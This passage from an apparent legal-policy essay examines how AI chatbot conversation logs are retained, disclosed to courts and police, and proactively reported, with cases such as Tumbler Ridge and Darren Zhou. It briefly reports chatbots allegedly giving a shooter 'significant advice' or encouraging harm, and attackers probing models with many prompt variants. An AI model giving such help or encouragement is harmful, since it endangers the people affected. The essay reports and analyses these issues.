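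| Business accounts | Administrators choose the period; 30 days for most API data (Oct. 2025) | Until the customer deletes them; 30 days for most API data (June 2026) | Separate terms (May 2026) | — |

Meta's general policy is to keep information "as long as we need it" and to decide case by case, according to a copy on the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas. For its Quest headsets, however, Meta stores transcripts of voice conversations for up to a year.

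Deleting a conversation may leave parts of it behind. ChatGPT can save uploaded files separately, so someone who deletes a chat about a photograph may still have the photograph in his library. Google has human reviewers read some conversations, which it disconnects from the user's account and keeps for up to three years. Police who asked for everything in the account probably wouldn't get these conversations, but they could still identify the user if he had typed his name in them.

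Companies can keep conversations much longer when their software flags them as dangerous, and police are especially likely to want these conversations. Anthropic keeps the text of flagged conversations for up to two years and the software's safety scores for up to seven. For as long as five years after the text is deleted, a court could learn that the software had flagged a message but be unable to read it. The score alone would be poor evidence of intent, because a novelist's murder scene might also have received a high score and nobody could read the message to check.

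Temporary chats can still leave records. OpenAI may keep a copy for 30 days for safety purposes, according to its *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. The owner of a company account with Anthropic can export "incognito" chats along with other conversations, according to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*.

### The copyright lawsuit against OpenAI

A copyright lawsuit has tested OpenAI's deletion promise more severely than any criminal case. The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI in federal court in New York. They wanted evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles, and much of it would be in ordinary users' conversations. They argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve the output logs it would otherwise have deleted.

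The order covered the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most API data, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It didn't cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, or businesses whose contracts stopped OpenAI from storing their data. OpenAI put the preserved conversations in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

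For several months, OpenAI couldn't keep its promise to most of its users. Ryan Schaefer wrote his messages about the damaged cars on August 28, 2025, while the order was in force. Even if he had deleted them that morning, OpenAI would have had to keep its copy. OpenAI told users it could use the preserved data only to meet legal obligations, but a search warrant creates one, so police might have been able to get a chat that Schaefer thought was gone.

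OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025. In an October update, OpenAI wrote that it would still store a limited set of data from April to September because the Times continued to demand it. A user who deleted a chat that summer therefore couldn't know when OpenAI would erase it.

The publishers also wanted to read users' conversations. OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million conversations from a period before the preservation order, but later proposed to search the sample and hand over only the relevant ones. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details. OpenAI objected that almost all of them had nothing to do with the case. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026. He thought the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting access protected users well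 enough.

OpenAI had relied on an earlier case about secretly recorded phone calls. Stein answered that ChatGPT users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily. Six weeks later, Rakoff cited this ruling in *Heppner* for the broader idea that AI users lack "substantial privacy interests" in conversations they voluntarily disclose and the company keeps in the normal course of business.

Stein's ruling is weak support for that idea. He was deciding whether publishers could study a sample without names, which is very different from deciding whether prosecutors may read a named defendant's notes about his own case. It is also odd to treat the company's storage as a sign that users don't value their privacy, since many want a history so they can find their conversations again. Even the sample carried some risk, because software can remove a name and an address, but someone who describes his divorce,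 unusual job and small town may still be recognizable.

### What short and long retention cost

A short retention period limits what hackers can steal and what litigants can demand, but it can also destroy evidence that would help a defendant. When Jaswant Singh Chail told police that his chatbot had said his purpose was to live, the log showed that it had. If the app had erased the message after a week, the judge would have had only Chail's account.

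Short retention periods hurt defendants more than prosecutors. Under the Stored Communications Act, investigators can require a covered provider to preserve an account's records for 90 days while they apply for a warrant. They can renew the request, and they don't need a judge's approval to make it. The defense has no such power. If a man learns three months after a death that he is a suspect, the company may already have erased the messages he needs. If so, he can't compare the company's records with a prosecution screenshot that he says is fake.

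Long retention preserves this evidence, but it also preserves what millions of people who will never be accused of anything wrote in their worst moments. A longer log also gives investigators more messages to choose from. At the hypothetical rate used earlier of one incriminating-looking message in every 5,000, an innocent person who writes five messages a day has about a 3% chance of writing at least one in a month and about an 84% chance over five years.

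AI companies also want logs so they can catch people who misuse their models. In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days of retention for its most capable models, even for businesses with contracts under which it had previously kept nothing. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* points out that some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. Software that checks each prompt separately and then deletes it could miss the pattern.

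Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that banks, hospitals and law firms found it hard to use models on those terms, and that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the models. In August, OpenAI promised to keep offering zero retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated checks that look for patterns across conversations and send its staff only the type and severity of a problem. The main exception to zero retention is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps so that people can review and report them.

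Anthropic changed its approach in September. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets businesses store the logs in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys, while Anthropic's software scans the logs for serious misuse. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases, and until then it let eligible customers use the models with zero retention.

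These systems change who holds the evidence. If a bank employee used Claude to plan a fraud, investigators would have to go to the bank for the conversation. A business that controls its logs also has to search them and hand over whatever is relevant to a lawsuit. The Washington Post noted that OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer zero retention for personal accounts, so ordinary users don't have this choice.

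### Encryption that the company can't open

In May 2026 Meta launched Incognito Chat, a mode for individual users that promises more privacy than competitors' temporary chats. According to Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI*, the conversations aren't saved, and "not even Meta" can read them.

This is harder to achieve with a chatbot than with a messaging app. An encrypted text can pass through a company's servers in a form that only the recipient's phone can unlock, but a model has to read a prompt to answer it. Meta processes the prompt inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the server that, according to Meta, its own staff can't see into. Users have to trust that this protection works. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) reports that critics have questioned the mechanism meant to let outsiders verify it.

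If it works as Meta describes, police couldn't get the conversation from Meta with a warrant. They could still find a screenshot on the user's phone, or read the screen before the messages disappear. Many known logs came from phones. In a case like Schaefer's, encryption on the server would have made no difference unless the app had also erased the messages from his phone.

eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* asks who can scrutinize an AI system if even the company can't see what users asked. Suppose a chatbot encouraged a teenager to kill himself in this mode. His parents might never find out, and if they suspected it, neither they nor Meta could prove what the chatbot had written. An optional private mode is reasonable for adults with embarrassing questions. It would be a bad default for a companion app, where people form attachments over months and any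 harm may come from the whole conversation.

### The duty to preserve evidence

Someone who reasonably expects a lawsuit in an American court has to stop deleting relevant records, including chats and emails, even if nobody has asked for them yet. If he loses chats because he didn't take reasonable steps to keep them, and nothing can replace them, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a federal judge order measures to repair the harm to the other side. If he meant to deprive the other side of the chats, the judge can tell jurors to presume that they were unfavorable to him, or even decide the case against him.

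Automatic deletion does not excuse losing evidence, so a person who receives a letter threatening a lawsuit should turn off Gemini's 18-month auto-delete and stop discussing the dispute in temporary chats. Google lost evidence this way in the antitrust case brought by Epic Games. Its employees had used an internal messaging setting that erased messages after 24 hours, and in 2023 the judge told jurors they could infer that the lost messages would have hurt Google.

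An AI company generally has no duty to save evidence for other people's lawsuits. In a custody dispute, for example, OpenAI won't keep chats the husband deletes just because his wife might need them, so her lawyer should write to him early and demand that he preserve them. The company's own duty begins when it expects to be a party to a lawsuit, such as when a family's lawyer writes to it about a suicide. Before then, relatives should be careful about closing a dead person's account, because doing so can lead to their best evidence being deleted within 30 days.

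### European limits on storage

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires, and it often gives people a right to have their data erased. It doesn't set a specific time limit. A company could probably defend keeping a dangerous message for two years if it needed that long to investigate abuse, but it would have more trouble defending two years for ordinary conversations, such as requests for recipes.

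The right to erasure has exceptions for data needed for legal claims and for data that a company must keep under EU or member state law. The second exception doesn't cover data kept under an American judge's order. OpenAI could have relied on the exception for legal claims, although it would have been hard to argue that every European's deleted chats were necessary for a newspaper's lawsuit in New York.

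In its own list of questions and answers, OpenAI asked whether the preservation order violated the GDPR. It replied that it had to follow the law and that the Times's demand didn't match its privacy standards, but it didn't say yes or no. When its obligation ended, OpenAI said it no longer had to keep any conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

The GDPR still applies to a log with the names removed if someone could reasonably work out whose it is. It also gives Europeans a right to a copy of their personal data, so a suspect who acts quickly can ask for his log as evidence before the company erases it.

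### Why a fair reading requires more storage

Even a word-for-word log can mislead a court. If a chatbot suddenly starts encouraging a man to take revenge on his brother, the prompts and outputs alone may not show whether the cause was something he typed, an old memory entry, a new system prompt or a switch to a more agreeable model. The DelusionEval tests showed that the choice of model can matter a great deal.

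To judge a conversation log fairly, a court would need to know which model wrote each reply and what system prompt and memory entries it had at the time. The company would therefore have to store more than it shows the user, which conflicts with the usual privacy advice to store as little as possible.

Most of the extra material isn't very private. A model's version is a short label that reveals nothing about the user. Millions of people may share one system prompt, so the company can save each version once and attach its number to every reply. Memory entries are harder to justify keeping, because they are personal and the software keeps revising them. An entry might describe the man as furious with his brother in March and as close to him by June. If the company saves only the latest version, nobody can tell what the chatbot was given in March.

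Companies should save the memory entries that each reply relied on and keep them for exactly as long as they keep the reply. If a user deleted a memory, copies of it would then remain with the old replies that relied on it, and the company should tell the user so. These records would also be useful for temporary chats, because OpenAI lets users start one that draws on existing memories without adding new ones.

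The model's label is much more useful if the model still exists. In 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models, the numbers that make up a trained model. An expert could give an old model the man's conversation several hundred times and count how often it encourages him. A single rerun would prove little because the replies vary. Companies may object that their system prompts are trade secrets, but judges regularly protect trade secrets by restricting who can see them. If another business built the app, it probably wrote its own system prompt, so lawyers would have to ask that business for it.

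### What users believe and what a warning should contain

Users seldom read privacy policies, but a judge may hold them to the wording. Judge Rakoff used Anthropic's policy, in the version of February 19, 2025, to find that Heppner's conversations were not confidential. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists five later sets of changes, including one in 2025 that introduced the choice about training and the five-year retention period for people who agree to it. A lawyer arguing about what a user expected needs the version in force when the user had the conversation.

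Anthropic announced that change in a pop-up window and required existing users to choose by October 8, 2025, if they wanted to keep using Claude. That is better notice than a revised web page, though people often click through a pop-up to get back to what they were doing. TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* quotes an unusually direct message that Gemini has displayed: "Humans review some saved chats to improve Google AI." The message also explains how to stop future reviews, but the quoted part doesn't mention police or opposing lawyers.

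Kwesi and colleagues studied 354 American adults who used a chatbot for emotional or social support at least monthly. Each participant imagined talking to a new chatbot about anxiety, depression or a relationship, and rated on a seven-point scale how four privacy controls would affect their willingness to use it. The ability to delete conversations or the whole account increased willingness the most. Processing everything on the user's own device would keep far more from the company, but participants found it hard to understand and rated it lower.

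Many participants also doubted that deletion would work as promised, with good reason given the exceptions in the companies' policies and what happened to OpenAI's users in 2025. The participants rated imaginary chatbots, so the study can't show how much they would reveal to a real one. The paper also cites earlier research in which many users believed that laws such as HIPAA, the American health privacy law, protected their conversations. HIPAA mostly binds health care providers, insurers and the firms that work for them, so it usually doesn't cover what someone tells a general chatbot about their depression.

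A clear warning would correct these beliefs in a few sentences. For an ordinary ChatGPT account, it might read: "We keep this chat until you delete it, and usually for up to 30 days afterward. Police with a warrant may be able to get it, and so may someone who sues you. Talking to this chatbot is not like talking to your lawyer or doctor. Copies may stay on your phone." It should link to the exceptions, including the rules for flagged chats and the possibility that employees will read them.

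The best times to show the warning are when someone opens an account and again when they start asking about an arrest or a lawsuit. Interrupting a person who is describing suicidal thoughts would be riskier. Kwesi and colleagues found that extra login steps made people less willing to use a chatbot, even though they recognized the protection, because the steps got in the way when they felt vulnerable. A warning about police could have a worse effect, so the chatbot should first offer help to a person describing suicidal thoughts.

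Clear warnings could also weaken users' legal position. If a company plainly tells people that others may read their chats, a judge might find it slightly easier to decide that they had no reasonable expectation of privacy than if the same facts were buried in a long policy. Legislators could fix this by specifying that a truthful warning doesn't count as consent to disclosure or as a waiver of privilege.

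## When AI companies disclose or report conversations

An AI company can report a conversation to the police without being asked, as well as disclose one in response to a warrant or other legal demand. Unlike a legal demand, which comes from a government agency that already suspects someone, a proactive report starts with the company's own suspicion of the user, and no judge has looked at the evidence.

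### Demands from governments

Companies divide the data that governments demand into content and non-content. Content means prompts, outputs and uploaded files, and OpenAI generally requires a warrant before disclosing it. Non-content data, such as the user's name, email address and payment information, requires only a subpoena. Police can also make an emergency request, which doesn't involve a court.

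| Requests received | Content | Non-content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 | 20 | 0 |

OpenAI's newest figures, in *Trust & transparency*, cover only the requests it received, while its older reports also show how often it complied. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data from 84 accounts in response to content requests, up from 17 a year earlier. It disclosed data from 307 accounts in response to non-content requests, so governments get account details much more often than conversations. The Washington Post's figure of "more than 80 accounts" counts only the disclosures made in response to content requests.

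Anthropic supplied data for both content requests it received, which concerned eight accounts, but for only 7 of the 20 non-content requests. Google's *Global requests for user information* lists 236,520 requests concerning 510,794 accounts in the first half of 2024, and Google disclosed at least some data for 82% of the requests. Those figures cover Gmail, YouTube and all of Google's other services, so they don't show how many people had Gemini conversations disclosed.

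U.S. national security demands are reported separately and only in ranges. OpenAI reported receiving between 0 and 249 in the second half of 2025, so the actual number could be zero or could exceed the number of content requests it received.

### Narrowing a demand and telling the user

A company can object to an overly broad demand. OpenAI requires the requesting agency to specify the categories of data and the period it wants, and supplies only what the legal document covers. Google tries to narrow broad requests and sometimes refuses to produce anything, according to its *Requests for User Information FAQs*. If police investigating a fire on New Year's Day demanded a suspect's whole account, the company might offer only the data from December and January.

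Disclosing only part of a conversation log protects the suspect's privacy, but it can leave out context that would help him. In the invented case of the poisoned maple, a log that covered only August and September would omit Leo's question in March about saving the tree from a fungus. His lawyer would have to get the earlier messages from Leo's account, if Leo hadn't deleted them.

OpenAI promises to notify users before it gives their data to a government, so they can contest the demand, and Anthropic has a similar policy. Both companies make exceptions for emergencies and for cases where the law forbids notice. An American judge can impose a gag order if notice might, for example, lead the suspect to flee, destroy evidence or threaten a witness. OpenAI says it notifies the user once the order expires, but by then the police have had the conversations for months. OpenAI (2026) also promises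 to notify users before it discloses their data under a subpoena in a civil lawsuit, "where legally possible and appropriate."

### How OpenAI decides to call the police

In a proactive report, the company does the work that detectives would normally do. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process. Software scans users' messages and behavior for signs of trouble, using AI models and simpler tools such as lists of forbidden terms. Trained employees then read the flagged messages and the surrounding conversation, and look for patterns over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case to investigators, who assess the risk using structured criteria. OpenAI contacts the police if a conversation shows "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others."

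The words "to others" exclude most people who talk about suicide. CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that OpenAI doesn't automatically refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. ChatGPT directs those users to crisis lines, and OpenAI may notify the parents of a teenager whose account is linked to theirs.

The Washington Post reports that Anthropic will disclose limited information if it has a "good-faith belief" that this is necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property. This standard looks broader than OpenAI's in that it covers property. A plan to burn down an empty warehouse, for example, might meet Anthropic's standard but not OpenAI's. Microsoft writes that it discloses customer data "only when legally compelled to do so." Taken literally, that would rule out volunteering a conversation to the police.

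No transparency report shows how often any of this happens. OpenAI's emergency figures cover requests from the police, not its own reports to them, and a spokesperson declined to tell Waldvogel and De Vynck how many users the company had reported. Figures do exist for child sexual abuse material, which US law requires online providers to report when they find it. OpenAI sent 126,597 such reports to the national clearinghouse in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic sent 15,079.

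### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself.

Eight months earlier, she had spent several days describing gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's software flagged the account, and about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI banned her account but didn't call the police. She opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

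In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in June 2025. She said OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may never mention a target, a weapon or a date. It would now refer the same account to the police, she wrote, "if it were discovered today." She sent the letter 16 days after the shooting, when some of these changes were already several months old. OpenAI had apparently not rechecked the accounts it had already banned when it relaxed its criteria.

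O'Leary also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. The second promise may matter more, because if the company bans a dangerous user without reporting them, that person can open a new account and the company loses track of them.

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI in April, and thirty more people who had been at the school sued in September. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes their central allegation. The plaintiffs say OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended calling the police, but Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved. The complaint makes the claim about Lehane "on information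 and belief," which means the plaintiffs think it is true but don't have direct proof. Internal emails should settle the question if the case reaches discovery.

British Columbia filed its own suit in California on September 21, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy," as Owen reported in *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* (2026). The province will probably have to show that a call would have prevented it, not only that it could have, and a police visit in June might have changed nothing by February.

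OpenAI's decision is also hard to judge without reading what Van Rootselaar typed. The province's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). In October the company went to court to challenge an order from the province's privacy commissioner for documents about her use of ChatGPT (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026). OpenAI may have sound legal reasons for resisting, but it is asking people to accept its reading of a conversation they can't see.

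JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026) notes that it is uncertain whether OpenAI had a legal duty to call anyone. The obvious precedent in California is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student told his therapist that he meant to kill a young woman, and the therapist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained him. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist in this position must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. The families could argue that OpenAI, like the therapist, had learned of a threat and had experts to assess it. OpenAI could answer that it wasn't treating Van Rootselaar, and that *Tarasoff* concerned a victim the therapist could identify.

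### Florida State University, Darren Zhou and the man in Brazil

In the Florida State University case, the complaint against OpenAI is more about what ChatGPT wrote than about whether the company should have reported the conversations. A gunman killed two people and wounded six there in April 2025. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a 20-year-old student, who was awaiting trial a year later. In April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI after reviewing logs that he said showed ChatGPT giving Ikner "significant advice." According to Ars Technica's *Florida probes ChatGPT role in mass shooting* (2026), Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person," it would face murder charges.

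But ChatGPT isn't a person, and aiding a crime normally requires intent to help. Prosecutors would have to show that someone at OpenAI had that intent, and nothing Uthmeier described suggests that any employee had read the conversations before the shooting. OpenAI denies responsibility. Florida also filed a civil suit in June, accusing the company of failing to warn users that ChatGPT could be dangerous. That claim looks easier to prove because it doesn't depend on anyone wanting the shooting to happen.

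Waldvogel and De Vynck write that OpenAI has promised to be more proactive since the shootings in Canada and Florida. It published its account of its reporting process a week after Uthmeier announced the investigation, and the next month it reported a Florida man, Darren Zhou, to the FBI, which told the police in Palm Beach County. Zhou had told ChatGPT repeatedly since March that he planned to rape and murder his former girlfriend, and described waiting by her car to shoot her after volleyball practice.

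The police identified the woman and learned that Zhou had been sending her anonymous texts, such as "Cant wait to smell you." They charged him with stalking and making electronic threats. He pleaded guilty in August 2026 and received eight years of probation.

The texts were important evidence in this case. A man who describes a murder only to a chatbot may be fantasizing, as Gilberto Valle's lawyers successfully argued about his chats. Zhou was also frightening the woman he wrote about, which nobody at OpenAI could have known. The chats made the texts look more dangerous, and police cited the chats as proof that the threats were credible. The date when OpenAI's software first flagged him isn't public, so it's unclear whether two months passed because the messages got worse or because the review was slow.

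In the other known case, a man in Brazil told ChatGPT that he was looking for a contract killer to kill him and his 8-year-old son. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to the Brazilian authorities, who arrested him. If he had wanted only his own death, OpenAI, under its policy, would more likely have directed him to a crisis line. Neither this case nor Zhou's seems to have changed OpenAI's published rules. In both, the process worked as OpenAI describes it, and the cases became public because the police made arrests. Mistaken reports would be much less likely to reach a newspaper.

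### The emergency exception

If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbot companies, they need an exception to volunteer a user's messages to the government. The relevant exception lets a company disclose content to a government agency if the company believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The act doesn't require the company to disclose.

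OpenAI's phrase "imminent and credible" fits that exception well, and the exception limits how far the company can lower its threshold. Suppose a user writes that he will kill his boss someday. A cautious company might want to tell the police, but it would be hard to call this an emergency that can't wait for a warrant. The company could argue instead that the user consented when he accepted its terms, but a judge who takes consent seriously may not accept a sentence in a long privacy policy as enough.

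The exception also covers only physical harm, so Anthropic would need some other ground for sending police a conversation about burning an empty warehouse. And the act defines a government agency as an American one, which may be one reason OpenAI took the Brazilian case to the FBI. OpenAI could have taken a similar route in June 2025.

Police can invoke the same exception by making an emergency request. OpenAI asks them to explain the danger, how the data would avert it, and why they don't have time to get a warrant. It disclosed data in response to one of the ten requests it received in the second half of 2025. Companies have good reason to be strict, since hackers obtained user data from Apple and Meta in 2021 by forging emergency requests from police.

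### When scanning makes a company an agent of the state

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. If a hotel cleaner finds a bomb in a guest's suitcase and calls the police, the guest can't have the bomb excluded from evidence because she had no warrant. He might succeed if the police had asked her to look. Courts generally ask whether the government knew of or encouraged the search, and whether the searcher meant to help the police or had her own reasons.

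OpenAI has its own reasons to scan conversations, such as avoiding lawsuits and keeping customers. Courts have mostly found the same of companies that scan for images of child abuse, relying on the fact that the law requires these companies to report what they find but not to look for it.

A law requiring AI companies to scan every conversation for threats would weaken this argument. In a 1989 case about drug tests for railroad workers, the US Supreme Court treated even some optional tests by private railroads as government searches, because federal regulations strongly encouraged them. Zhou couldn't have relied much on that ruling in 2026, but a defendant whose messages were found by a state-ordered scan would have a serious claim that the police needed a warrant first.

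Police also risk conducting a new search if they go beyond what a private searcher has already seen, though they may usually look at the same material again. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched a man's email attachments to known images of child abuse and reported them, although no Google employee had opened them. A federal appeals court held that an officer needed a warrant to open them. Other appeals courts have ruled the opposite way on similar facts.

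It therefore matters which messages in a chat log an employee read before the company reported them. Human review protects the prosecution's case as well as the user. If an OpenAI employee reads forty messages and sends them to the FBI, agents can probably read those forty without a warrant. If the company sends the whole account because software flagged one sentence, a defendant could argue that agents needed a warrant to read the rest.

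### Ten threats in 100 million conversations

Review also matters because real threats are rare. In a hypothetical example, a company has 100 million conversations, ten of which come from people who will attack someone. Its software catches 99% of real threats and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other conversations.

The software would catch 9.9 of the ten real threats on average. But it would also wrongly flag 0.1% of the other 99,999,990 conversations, or about 100,000, so only about one flag in 10,000 would be real. Even with these low error rates, almost all the flagged messages would come from thrillers, song lyrics, bad jokes and people having a terrible day.

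If employees spent five minutes on each flag, they would need more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work for one person. If all the conversations took place on one day, the company would need about a thousand reviewers.

The reviewers would also have to be extraordinarily accurate. If they recognized 95% of the real threats and wrongly passed on just 1% of the false alarms, they would still send about 1,000 harmless people to the next stage along with nine dangerous ones. If the company called the police at that point, fewer than one report in a hundred would concern a real threat. If a second team with the same error rates reviewed those cases, it would pass on roughly equal numbers of harmless and dangerous people.

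| Stage | Real threats remaining | False alarms remaining |
|---|---|---|
| After the software | 9.9 | 100,000 |
| After the first reviewers | 9.4 | 1,000 |
| After the investigators | 8.9 | 10 |

The last row is optimistic because it treats the two teams' mistakes as independent. A realistic short story that fools the first reviewer will probably fool the second, who reads the same words. If the investigators wrongly passed on 20% of the false alarms that reached them, the police would get 200 mistaken reports for every nine good ones. Outside information, such as whether the user owns a gun or has been texting the person he writes about, would help much more than a third reading of the same text.

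Nobody has published real figures for how often AI companies' reports to police are mistaken. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 of the bans, which at least shows that large-scale enforcement produces errors. Most of those bans probably had nothing to do with violence, and users can appeal an unfair ban, which they can't do with a visit from armed officers.

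### Where to set the threshold

The arithmetic is a strong argument against sending the police everything the software flags, but a poor defense of what happened in June 2025. A dozen employees were debating Van Rootselaar's messages, so her case was no longer just one of 100,000 flags. The families' best point is that trained people had read the conversation and some of them wanted to call the police.

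OpenAI has a reasonable worry about involving police. In a statement to the Globe and Mail, quoted in Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, it mentioned the "distress" a young person could suffer if officers arrived unannounced. Edelson represents the families and quotes this critically, but police visits to people in a mental health crisis do sometimes end badly. Contacting a relative is gentler but can also be more dangerous, since the relative may be the target, as Van Rootselaar's mother was.

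Police can check facts that a company can't. In Zhou's case they needed only to find the woman and ask her. This is a good reason to report a worrying case before every detail is clear, as OpenAI now says it does. But checking takes time, and a small police force that received a hundred unfounded reports might be slower to check the next one.

Civil liberties advocates worry more about the scanning that leads to reports than about any single report. The company's software scans every user's conversations to find a few dangerous ones, and the defense litigator Michael Price calls chat logs "a window into the soul." CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, blames Parliament for never setting rules on what a company must do when it detects danger. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, wants the law to require companies to report violent threats. He told Bond that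 only the people who profit from the technology examine the safety systems.

OpenAI's current threshold for calling the police seems about right as written. A company should call them when people who have read the whole conversation believe that someone is in danger soon, even if the user hasn't named a date. It should send the messages that support this belief, with enough of the surrounding conversation to show whether they might be fiction, and preserve the rest for a court. Accountability is weaker. OpenAI could publish how many users it reports and how often the police agree that the danger was real, without identifying anyone, so that outsiders could begin to judge whether it reports too many people or too few.

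### Whether reporting keeps people from asking for help

A person with violent thoughts may stop telling a chatbot about them if he knows that the police could find out. That would be a serious loss, because a chatbot can urge him to see a doctor or give his gun to a friend only if he confides in it.

No study seems to have tested whether reporting has this effect on chatbot users. The closest evidence concerns therapists. After *Tarasoff*, many states required therapists to warn potential victims, while others left the choice to the therapist or made no rule. The economist Griffin Edwards compared states over time and estimated in 2014 that the requirement had increased homicides by about 5%. One explanation is that dangerous patients stopped being frank or therapists avoided treating them.

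The estimate is a reason for caution, but states differ in many ways that affect homicide, and a single study of this kind can easily be wrong. A therapist can also explain the limits of confidentiality at the first appointment, while many chatbot users don't know that anyone might report them and so can't be deterred by the possibility. The effect may therefore grow as cases like Zhou's become better known. Keeping the police out of most suicide cases should limit the damage, but Zhou had also told ChatGPT that he planned to harm himself, and someone in that state may not trust the company to distinguish suicidal statements from threats to others.

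### Laws on reporting

Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34 on June 10, 2026, four months after the shooting. According to JURIST, the bill would make companies report their criteria and procedures for notifying the police when a user may harm others. It would also require chatbots to have crisis procedures for self-harm and violence. A new regulator could impose penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of a company's global revenue, whichever is greater, with higher fines for the most serious offenses (DLA Piper, 2026).

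The bill would thus force companies to reveal their rule without telling them what it should be. *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that British Columbia welcomed the bill but thought it fell short. In September the province also asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code. Ujjal Dosanjh, a former attorney general of the province, has suggested a provincial law that would make reporting such threats mandatory. The lawyer who writes as kylaleelawyer argues that this would be faster and more certain than suing OpenAI over an untested duty. It probably would be, but a company that is fined for each missed threat and not for mistaken reports will send the police far more mistaken reports. A mandatory law would need a narrow trigger, such as a human reviewer concluding that an attack is likely, but that trigger would give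 the company an incentive to employ fewer reviewers.

The European Union's Digital Services Act already imposes a duty of this kind. A hosting service that becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly tell the authorities. The act doesn't let member states impose a general duty to monitor users. How much of a chatbot the act covers is unclear, because it defines a hosting service as one that stores information at a user's request, and a private chat only partly fits that definition. Anthropic publishes reports under the act for "certain features" of Claude and treats the rest as outside it.

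California's law on companion chatbots, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators to refer suicidal users to crisis services. From July 2027, operators must also tell the state each year how many referrals they made, without identifying anyone. The law doesn't require them to tell the police about threats to other people, so in California, where OpenAI is based, companies still mostly decide for themselves whether to report those threats.
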